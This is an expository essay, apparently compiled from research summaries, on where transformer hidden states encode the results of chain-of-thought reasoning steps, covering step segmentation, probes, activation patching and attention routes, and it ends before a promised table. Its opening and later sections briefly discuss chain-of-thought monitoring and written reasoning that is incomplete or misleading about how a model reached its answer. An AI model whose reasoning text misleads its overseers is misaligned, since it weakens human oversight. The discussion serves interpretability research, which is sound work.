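# Where Transformers Represent the Content of Reasoning Steps

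## Reasoning steps, step boundaries and hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens include short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks and line breaks. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write out their reasoning this way before they answer. This reasoning text is called the chain of thought, and it usually consists of a series of steps.

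While the model writes, it computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, which is a vector of often several thousand numbers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, but warn that the text is an incomplete record of the reasoning behind an answer. This is one reason to look at the hidden states directly. The end of a step is a natural place to look because the model has just established something and has not yet used it.

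A small arithmetic problem will serve as the example from here on. Someone has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 5 pens away. How many are left? A model might write:

> Step 1: 3 × 4 = 12.
>
> Step 2: 12 − 5 = 7.

It might also slip:

> Step 1: 3 × 4 = 14.
>
> Step 2: 14 − 5 = 9.

The subtraction in the faulty chain is correct arithmetic. The error sits in step 1, and step 2 inherits it.

### The grid of positions and layers

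Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer can be pictured as a grid in which each column is the position of one token in the text and each row is a layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers, and the hidden state in each cell of its grid is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. At the bottom of the column, $h_i^{0}$ is the token's embedding, a vector the network looks up from the identity of the token alone. Each layer then makes two additions:

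$$a_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}\big(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\big)$$

$$h_i^{\ell} = a_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Real models also rescale the vectors, which the formulas leave out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum in a column the residual stream. At any layer, the state equals the original embedding plus everything the layers below have added. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, information stays there until a later layer cancels it.

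Only attention moves information between columns. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, h_j^{\ell-1}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one and depend on how well the state at position $i$ matches the state at position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and where in the receiving vector it writes the result. The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

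In the pen example, the hidden states at the full stop that ends step 1 can depend on the question and step 1 but not on step 2, so anything they contain about the subtraction is a prediction. The full stops after "12" and "14" start from the same embedding, so if their states differ in later layers, attention has brought in the difference from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues believed that part of the residual stream at a token's position often holds information about other tokens. But they worked out their detailed mechanisms in toy models with at most two layers, so how far this holds at the end of a reasoning step in a large model has to be tested.

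### From hidden state to written token, and back

To generate a token, the network converts the top state of the last column into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities. In the pen example, the top state at the equals sign has to favour "12". Once the program has drawn "12", that token enters the bottom of a new column as an embedding. If the model also gave "14" a probability of 30%, the new embedding does not record that.

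Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe this as a restriction on direction. Within one run of the network, information moves up through the layers or right through the positions, and it returns to the bottom only as a written token. They contrast this with proposals for "latent" chains of thought, in which the model feeds its final hidden state back in as input instead of writing a token. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe the same limit in terms of depth. In a model with $L$ layers, information travels at most $L$ steps in one run, however long the text is, whereas a chain of $T$ tokens links $T$ runs.

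Later positions can still attend to the hidden states at "=", "12" and the full stop, at every layer. When the model writes "12 − 5", it therefore has two possible sources for the 12, the written digits and any other information in the hidden states of step 1. The experiments are hard to interpret largely because these two sources are hard to tell apart.

Writing out the steps often makes a large difference to a model's accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems like the one about the pens. The model answered 85% correctly when it reasoned first, in chains averaging 179 tokens, and 9% when it had to answer at once. But on a film recommendation task, it scored 53% with a chain and 63% without.

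He et al. deleted the finished reasoning chains of open reasoning models before the models answered problems from the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as deleting the whole chain. They suggest that a single forward pass can extract the answer from the sentences in any order. This gives some support to treating sentence-sized pieces as units, at least when the model answers, but their order may still have mattered while the model was writing them.

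Llama 3.1 8B produces such chains because it is prompted to. Reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, write much longer ones. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models, which averaged 8,281 tokens of reasoning per problem. Researchers do not divide chains that long into steps by hand.

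### Rules for cutting a chain into steps

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping reasoning early, briefly surveys the rules in use, which range from treating each sentence as a step to having a second model segment the text. The most common rule splits the text at delimiters, especially blank lines (two consecutive newline characters).

Using blank lines as step boundaries rests partly on precedent. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites PRM800K, a large set of solutions in which newlines separated the steps that human annotators judged, but acknowledges that direct validation of any such rule remains limited. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some statistical evidence, reprinting counts from one reasoning model of which tokens come before words that signal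 a change of course. "Alternatively" followed a blank line 95% of the time, "Wait" 81% (though the paper's text says about 90%), and "Hmm" only 30%. Turns in the reasoning therefore often follow a blank line, but a fair number happen in the middle of a paragraph.

Blank lines also appear where no step ends. *StepWiser* (2025) describes the typical case, in which a model puts a blank line before and after an equation, and the rule separates the calculation from the sentence that introduces it. If our model had written "First, find the total number of pens:" and then "3 × 4 = 12" after a blank line, the rule would count two steps, and the first would have no result. The opposite failure occurs when a model separates steps with single newlines, which the rule merges into one step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes the rule's weakness and uses a stricter pattern, a blank line that follows a sentence-ending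 mark. This would fix the pen example but not the single-newline problem.

Splitting a chain at every sentence, as *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does, gives smaller and purer pieces. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared splitting by paragraph and by sentence on 100 chains, labelling each piece by the kind of mental process it expressed. Paragraphs contained a single kind in 73.2% of cases and sentences in 89.0%, but splitting by sentence raised the number of pieces per chain from 111.7 to 182.3. Guan and colleagues instead merged neighbouring paragraphs until the pieces averaged about 256 tokens, which is longer than the whole pen solution.

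Some researchers have the model label its steps. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompted versions of Llama 3.1 8B to begin each step with the word "Step" and a number. This format is fairly natural for the instruction-tuned version, which used it in 64.5% of its GSM8K answers without being told to. The other answers used paragraphs separated by blank lines (11.2%), single lines (9.2%), one undivided block (8.9%) or numbered lists (6.2%). No simple rule for finding step boundaries fits all five layouts.

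Other methods split the chain of thought at particular words. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses transitions such as "Now" and "So", with a separate word list for each model. On 545 chains about graduate-level science questions, this gave an average of 62.1 steps per chain, and 91.5% of the steps matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini. The match shows that a word list can approximate GPT-5 Mini's segmentation with less compute, but not that this segmentation is correct. *Reasoning Jury* adds that a model used as the segmenter makes different cuts from one attempt to the next and may alter the text. Altered text is a serious problem for work on hidden states, because the states belong to the original tokens.

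Finally, researchers can insert their own boundaries into the text. *Think in Sentences* (2026) adds a special delimiter at the end of each sentence because ordinary punctuation has too many other uses (a full stop also appears in "3.14"). *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) inserts a pause token between steps during training. This makes the boundary unambiguous but also changes the model under study.

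### Which token is the boundary?

After dividing the reasoning into steps, a researcher must choose which token's hidden state represents the end of each step. Sun and colleagues use the token just before the next "Step" marker. Their labels are slightly confusing because the state they label step 2 comes from the end of step 1. Kim and colleagues use the full stop before the inserted pause. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses "step-terminal" states, which it locates by pattern matching. These methods may select different tokens, whose hidden states may not contain the same information.

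A blank line can also be encoded by many different tokens. Guan and colleagues listed every vocabulary entry that contains two consecutive newlines and found 671 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 565 in each of the five other models they examined. In each vocabulary, one entry is the blank line alone, and the rest combine it with adjacent characters, such as a full stop, a colon, a closing bracket or extra spaces. Between 155 and 189 of these entries occurred in each model's chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the entry combining a full stop with a blank line made up 85% of all occurrences, and the blank line alone made up under 3%. The audit covered 577 million tokens and found no case where the two newlines were split into separate tokens.

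A study that searched GPT-OSS-20B's output for the bare blank-line token would therefore miss nearly all the boundaries. A subtler problem is that two boundary states can differ simply because their tokens have different embeddings, before attention has contributed anything. For example, a colon fused with a blank line usually introduces an equation, while a full stop fused with one ends a statement.

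In the pen example, the number 12 could be present at any of several positions around the end of step 1. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) sorts a chain's tokens by role, with separate categories for equals signs, results and step markers, and the same approach helps here. The table separates the full stop from the blank line, although in most models they would usually share one position.

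| Position | What the embedding supplies | What the model must predict there |
|---|---|---|
| Equals sign | "=" | the result, 12 |
| Result | "12" | the full stop |
| Full stop | "." | the blank line |
| Blank line | a line break | the start of step 2 |
| Next marker | "Step" | the number 2 |

At the equals sign, the model has to work out 12 before it appears in the text. At the result token, the embedding already supplies 12, so finding it in the hidden state is unsurprising. (Some models split numbers into digits, so the result takes up two positions.) From the full stop onwards, the embeddings contain no information about pens or products, and the next token is mostly punctuation or formatting. If the hidden states there contain 12, attention has carried it over from earlier positions, even though it is of little use for predicting the next token.

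The hidden states at the end of step 1 might hold the result, a summary of the text so far, or a preparation for subtracting 5. These are hard to tell apart in the correct chain because all of them involve 12. The faulty chain separates some of the possibilities, since the state at the full stop could contain the 14 that the model wrote, the 12 that it should have written, or some sign that the two disagree. Researchers look for such contents with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, and test their effects with patching, which copies a state from one run into another. Even if a probe recovers 14 from the state at the full stop, step 2 may have taken its 14 from the written digits instead. And a state that reliably indicates an error may still not show whether the error was in the multiplication or the subtraction.

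## What it means for a hidden state to represent a step

Researchers often write that a hidden state "represents" or "encodes" the result of a step. Applied to the full stop after "3 × 4 = 12", this could mean any of four things:

- The information is present, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out the 12 from the state.
- A simple probe can read the 12 from the state.
- The model itself can recover the 12, because its later computation can turn the state into something it acts on.
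- The model's later output depends on the state's containing 12.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

### Why almost everything is present

Because attention is causal, a hidden state is a function of the text so far and the model's weights. Write $X$ for that text, $H = f_\theta(X)$ for the hidden state, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $Z$ for some outcome, such as whether the final answer will be correct. The mutual information $I(Z;H)$ measures how far knowing $H$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. The data-processing inequality then gives

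$$I(Z; H) = I\big(Z; f_\theta(X)\big) \le I(Z; X)$$

Processing can lose information but cannot create it. If a probe at the end of step 1 predicts that the chain will fail, an ideal reader with the same text and the model's weights could predict the failure at least as well, by running the model if necessary.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) made this argument about grammatical labels and BERT, an earlier language model. It added the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same states. The inequality then becomes an equality, and the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved the assumption for the kind of transformer described here. With randomly initialised weights and ordinary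 training, two different texts give different states at the last token with probability one, though coarse rounding of the numbers can break this guarantee. The paper reported no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Its algorithm also rebuilt the exact text from the states at all positions of one layer. Rebuilding the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but the paper left an efficient method to future work.

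By this standard, the state at the full stop contains the 12, the boxes and every word of the question. The theorem also holds before training, so the same is true of a network with random weights. The presence of information in this sense is therefore almost no evidence of what a model has learned.

Probing can measure accessibility, or how easily a limited reader can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues called this "ease of extraction" and urged the field to define it properly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, and they count the bits she needs to send him the labels using a probe. The count reflects how well the probe performs and how much effort it takes to reach that performance. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*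 (2021) defines information for a reader with a finite amount of training data. Under that definition the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a hidden state can give such a reader more information than the raw text does, and in this sense a probe on hidden states can beat a predictor that sees only the text.

### What a simple probe can read

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

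$$p = \sigma(w^\top \tilde{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the hidden state with each dimension rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is high for positive examples and low for negative ones, while the language model stays fixed. Mehrafarin and Konstas used probes of this form to predict whether moving a state from a chain of thought into another run of the model would produce the right answer.

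They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^+ = p^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B were positive, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been 83% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.5. The trained probes averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks. AUROC measures only ranking, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when positives are rare.

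A hidden state can contain information that a given probe cannot read. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471=" and tried to read the first digit of the model's answer from the state at the equals sign. A probe that mapped the state to a single number, $w^\top h + b$, did poorly at every layer. A probe with a separate weight vector for each digit reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers, as did one that projected the state onto a plane and read the digit from the angle. The digits lie roughly on a circle, so no single direction orders them from 0 to 9. The first two probes are both linear in the hidden state, so even "linearly readable" needs a precise definition.

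Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found the same thing in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. A probe built from sine and cosine waves recovered the exact numbers almost perfectly in most of the models they tried, though it did badly on OLMo 2 32B. Earlier results from linear probes had suggested that models store numbers imprecisely. A probe may therefore fail because it is built for the wrong shape of representation.

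A successful probe may have computed the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan could also read the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, on a set of sums half of which the model got wrong. The digits of both numbers were already readable at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but the correct sum became readable only in deep layers. They concluded that the probe probably refines partial, noisy information about the result, rather than reading the two numbers and adding them. That seems right, though the probe had only 560 training sums from which to learn addition, and it might still have finished a calculation that the model had half done.

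### From readable to used

Suppose a probe reads 12 from the full stop's state in the top layer. The model cannot use that state in step 2, because there is no higher layer to attend to it. The state is used only to predict the next token, here a blank line.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a comparable case in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states did not affect the predictions. In the middle layers, replacing the states flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. The four claims therefore do not strictly build on one another, since a model can depend on a state that a probe reads badly.

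A wrong answer does not show that a model cannot recover the right one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies a task in which a model sees a list of names paired with items, then some distracting text, and must give the item that belongs to one name. On trials that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong, a probe still picked the right item 73% of the time. This does not show that the model lost the information between the hidden state and the output, and the paper gives a simple counterexample. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, let the state hold $Z$, and let the model's scores for the two answers be $0$ and $Z-2$. The model chooses the answer with the higher score, and the second score is always negative, so it always answers 0. But the second score still determines $Z$ exactly, so the information reaches the scores and is lost only when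 the model chooses the higher one.

They then compared decoders trained on the final hidden state with decoders trained only on the answer scores. On the errors of a fully trained Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, they detected no advantage for the hidden state, but the test was weak because it had only about 20 training examples per answer.

A model may also be able to recover information that it does not use. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that a hidden state from a chain that ended in a wrong answer can lead the same model to the right answer when patched into a run that answers directly. This evidence is weaker for yes-or-no questions, because a patch that merely flips the answer also counts as a success.

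Moving a state in this way is called activation patching. To apply it to the pen problem, run the model on the faulty chain and store its state at the full stop after "14", in layer $\ell$. Then run it on the correct chain and overwrite the state at the same place:

$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{correct chain}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{faulty chain})$$

The layers above continue from the new state, and the model continues generating text. If step 2 now begins "14 − 5", the model's output depended on that state. If it still begins "12 − 5", the result is ambiguous, because the model can still attend to the written 12 and the unchanged states around it.

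A patch also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the number 12, so researchers need to compare it with an equally large but irrelevant one. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed a hidden state towards the item their probe had decoded, they corrected 174 of the trained Pythia model's 271 errors. A random push of the same size corrected 21. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but as they point out, it does not show that the undisturbed model uses that direction.

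A probe's weights also don't reveal which direction the model uses. A probe may weight a dimension heavily just to cancel noise that it shares with a more informative one. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for Llama 3.1 8B, the weight vector had a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the direction along which the two classes of states differed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by breaking a probe for true and false statements into features and switching them off in groups. When features were chosen by taking their activity into account, switching them off flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off those best aligned with the probe's weights.

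### Controls for a probe

The first precaution is to split the data by question. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million states per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, but these came from only 9,120 questions, and states from one chain resemble each other. If a chain's states are split between the training and test sets, a probe can score well by identifying the question. They therefore kept all of a question's states in the same set, so that each probe was tested only on questions it had not been trained on.

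A probe can also exploit a state's position in the chain. In their data, early states were more often positive than late ones, so a probe could score above chance just by estimating position. To measure this, they adapted the control tasks from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). A control task replaces the real labels with artificial ones, and the difference between the real score and the control score is the probe's selectivity. One of their controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved only the success rate at each position. Probes trained on this control reached a mean AUROC of 0.55, against 0.84 for the real ones. Another control gave every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. Probes trained on this control scored 0.62, so position is readable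 from the states, but it explains only a small part of the real result.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity, because it penalises memorisation and favours weak probes that underestimate what a state contains. Their objection is sound if the aim is to estimate total information, but measuring accessibility requires a limited probe, and the control shows how much of that probe's score comes from something trivial.

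Difficulty is a subtler problem, because a probe can predict success by recognizing which problems are easy. If five problems are so easy that every chain succeeds and five are so hard that every chain fails, a probe that gives all states from the easy problems a higher score would reach an AUROC of 1 without distinguishing any two steps of the same chain. Comparing successful and failed chains for the same problem removes this shortcut. A probe may also detect that a chain has run unusually long, which matching chains by length or giving the length to a baseline predictor would expose.

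More generally, one can ask what the hidden state adds to something already known. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline $B$ with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another on $B$ together with the hidden state $H$. The gain is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, H)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains for the best probe of a chosen type $\mathcal V$. In the pen example, $B$ could be the embedding of the written result. A probe that reads 12 at the result token would then gain nothing, as it should.

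When the baseline is a predictor that sees only the text, the comparison shows whether anyone needed to open the model up at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls its score the floor and reports how much of the distance from the floor to the best achievable score a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to well-known results. Published probes had predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's hidden states with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that counted short word sequences in the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. By contrast, probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, reached 0.97 while the text classifier was at chance. A strong text baseline means that the probe's score is no evidence that the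 hidden states represent the property, although they still may. The baseline matters even more for reasoning steps, because the text states the result outright and often signals doubt with words such as "Wait".

### Two views of what carries the reasoning

Whether end-of-step states matter depends partly on what carries a chain of thought forward. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that the written tokens do. It compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who solves a problem by adding one word to a whiteboard each time. Its first premise is that only the text persists from one run of the network, or cycle, to the next. In practice, programs also keep a cache of keys and values, which attention computes from the hidden states at earlier positions, but this only saves time because the model could rebuild the cache exactly from the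 text. The second premise is that one cycle can compute only a limited amount, so a long calculation has to pass through the tokens. The paper does not conclude that the text explains the reasoning, since a program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one, and its notes would work perfectly for the program but mislead anyone else.

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat the path of hidden states as the main object of study. Wang's empirical premises are that the written reasoning is often an incomplete or misleading account of how a model reached its answer, that an answer can be read from hidden states before the model writes it, and that altering those states can improve reasoning without changing the prompt. Wang contrasts this position with the views that reasoning depends on the meaning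 of the written steps or on extra computation of any form.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Levy and colleagues' first premise repeats the data-processing argument, and it is true for an ordinary run. It is compatible with much hidden computation within each cycle, so finding an answer in the hidden states before it appears in the text is not evidence against their position. The disagreement is over whether the text or the hidden states have more influence on what comes next. Observing a model cannot settle this, because without intervention the same text always produces the same hidden states.

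Wang proposes separating them with six conditions: an unmodified run, a meaningful change to the text, an equally long change without the relevant meaning, a targeted change to the hidden states, an equally strong but irrelevant change to the hidden states, and extra computation alone. In Wang's experiments, interventions on hidden states did best on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K school word problems. Written steps did best on HotpotQA when the answer had to go through a written search plan, and extra computation did best on MATH. The winning margins were between 1.9 and 3.4 points of accuracy. Wang had predicted this pattern, which strengthens the evidence, but with only one natural dataset for each kind of task, the results support little more than a working assumption. Wang also presents it as a default, to be given up if better-matched experiments contradict it.

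The most direct test of whether the model reads a result from the hidden states at the end of a step would be to change the written "12" to "14" while restoring the states at the full stop and blank line to what they were when the text said 12. If step 2 then begins "14 − 5", the model took the number from the digits or the states at their position. If it begins "12 − 5", the restored states supplied the number. A further check would be to delete the cache after the model has written some of step 2 and have the model recompute it from the text. Any remaining influence of the restored states must then have passed through the written tokens.

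## How information about earlier tokens reaches a boundary

When the model writes step 2, it can take the 12 from the written digits or from a copy that attention has carried to the full stop. Models seem to differ a good deal in how much they use each route.

### The attention calculation

A head multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q = W_Q h$, a key $k = W_K h$ and a value $v = W_V h$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, and values are what it moves. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and converts the resulting scores into weights:

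$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one.

Take a head with four-entry queries, so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$. Suppose that the query at the full stop matches the key of a result well and the keys of the two operands slightly. With invented numbers, and leaving out the question and the words "Step 1:", the calculation might go like this:

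| Token | $q \cdot k$ | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.095 |
| × | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.095 |
| = | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.704 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The head then adds up the value vectors in these proportions. Suppose that the value vectors for "12", "3" and "4" are each one unit long and point in different directions, and that the other three value vectors are zero. The sum is 0.70 units along the 12 direction and about 0.10 along each of the 3 and 4 directions. The matrix $W_O$ turns this sum into a vector with the same dimension as the hidden state, and the layer adds it to the residual stream at the full stop. In the faulty chain, the same weights would give a sum with 0.70 units along the 14 direction.

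Because the head delivers an average, it matters how the model encodes numbers. If each value stored only a magnitude, the full stop would receive 9.1, which appears nowhere in the step. When each number has its own direction, later layers can still tell the three apart.

The sum has one term per token, so researchers can trace each token's contribution separately. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) rate each contribution by how close it is to the full sum, rather than by its attention weight. This matters at punctuation marks, because a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the sum.

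### Relay and direct re-reading

At the colon in "Step 2:", the model has to produce the 12 again. A head at the colon can attend to the token "12" (direct re-reading) or to the full stop, which holds a copy of it (relay).

Relay takes at least two layers. If a head in layer 10 copies the 12 to the full stop, a head at the colon can read it from there only in layer 11 or above. If the second head gives the full stop a weight of 0.5 and passes the 12 direction on unchanged, 0.35 units arrive at the colon. Direct re-reading can happen as early as the first layer, because the embedding of "12" already identifies the number. Both routes can operate together, and their contributions add up in the residual stream at the colon.

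A transformer can summarize a sentence at its full stop, but nothing in the architecture forces later tokens to get the sentence's content from there. Boundaries are often described as the natural place for a summary. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that the state at a full stop encodes the whole preceding sentence, partly because this is the earliest position where the whole sentence is available. Causal attention does make the content available there, but it is equally available at every later position, and the last word of the sentence already has access to all the same words. The full stop adds only the information that the sentence has ended.

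Combining information from earlier tokens at the full stop might be useful. No single token shows whether "3 × 4 = 12" is correct, so some position has to combine the three numbers. If the model does this at the full stop, every later token can reuse the result. Training can produce this behaviour even though the next token is only a line break, because prediction errors on later tokens also adjust the computation at the full stop.

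McCoy and colleagues took the states at full stops from seven language models and trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from a single state. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes at any of the five layers they tested in each model. Counting only word-for-word matches, it was typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time for sentences with more varied grammar. A description based on word order also fitted the states much better than one based on grammatical roles. At least for short sentences, the state at the full stop therefore seems to hold something closer to the exact wording than to a summary.

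McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model itself uses such information, using GPT-OSS-20B and six tasks, including short arithmetic problems such as "7 + -6 * 3". They replaced the model's states for the input, at all layers, with vectors computed from a formula and checked whether it still answered correctly. In the best formula, each token's state contained that token and all the tokens before it, and the model came within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on every task. Formulas in which each state contained only its own token did worse. This is evidence that the model uses accumulated context, but context also accumulates at ordinary words and digits, so the result doesn't suggest a special role for boundaries.

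A result from CodeLlama-13B points towards direct re-reading. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts that describe the contents of several boxes and then a series of operations on them, such as removing an object. Probes for these operations became steadily less accurate through the text at the token naming the box, but their accuracy stayed level at the token naming the object. Interventions on the signal marking a removal also worked at the object's token throughout the text, but not at the box's. This pattern fits better with information staying at the original objects' tokens until a question requires it than with a running inventory for each box, which one would expect to find at the box's token.

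### Summaries at commas and full stops

The idea that punctuation carries summaries comes largely from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which studied how models represent whether a text is positive or negative. The paper found that some attention heads in GPT-2 small copied sentiment from words like "horrible" to a later, neutral word, "movie", and that other heads read it from there. It named this copying the "summarization motif". The final position also attended directly to the emotional words.

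Tigges and colleagues mainly tested Pythia 2.8B on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Each story ends by saying that one of them "feels very", and they measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". The heads involved attended mainly to the comma after the relevant phrase, and less to the words in it. The researchers then swapped in value vectors from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept all attention weights at their original values so that the model couldn't respond to the change by attending somewhere else.

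Replacing the values of the whole phrases, including the commas, reduced the gap by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37%, so about half of the effect passed through the two commas. Because the attention weights were frozen, the experiment measured how much the model normally draws on the commas, not whether it could work without them.

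The punctuation became more important with distance. In a version where full stops ended the phrases, replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the phrases. When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each phrase, the ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Step 2 of the pen problem reuses the 12 after only a few tokens, so direct re-reading seems more likely there, judging by these figures. In a long chain, a result may lie hundreds of tokens back, and a trend measured only up to 22 extra tokens is a weak basis for predictions at that distance.

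They also tested natural text, using film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Deleting the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, and deleting it only at commas lowered it to 82%. The paper concludes that nearly half of the effect ran through the commas. The paper also measured the gap between the scores for the two answers, which fell by 71% when the direction was deleted from every token and by 18% when it was deleted only at commas. By that measure, the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect. Deleting random directions changed each measure by less than 1%.

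It is less clear how far this carries over to reasoning. Sentiment is spread over several words and can be summarized as roughly one number, so it helps to combine it at one position. The result of a calculation already has its own token. A judgement that something in the step looks wrong would be more like sentiment, because it also depends on several tokens. In reasoning chains, patching the states at punctuation has so far had only weak effects.

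### Reconstructing the context and removing tokens

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared punctuation with other kinds of token. They combined the states of one token from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Their score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens, so a low score means an easy reconstruction. On fragments of Wikipedia, the easiest tokens were determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation marks, and the hardest were nouns and adjectives. The pattern held across models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

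The paper suggests that models may use such minor words to aggregate memory. Two more modest explanations don't require later tokens to read anything from these positions. First, a comma or "the" has little meaning of its own, so the context stands out more in its state than in a noun's, where the noun's own rich meaning takes up room. Second, the model needs the context at "the" to predict the noun that follows.

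The researchers tested whether the tokens matter for performance by deleting them from the input. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong, in which the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, GPT-4o chose which stop words (common function words) and punctuation marks to delete, with instructions to leave the meaning unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

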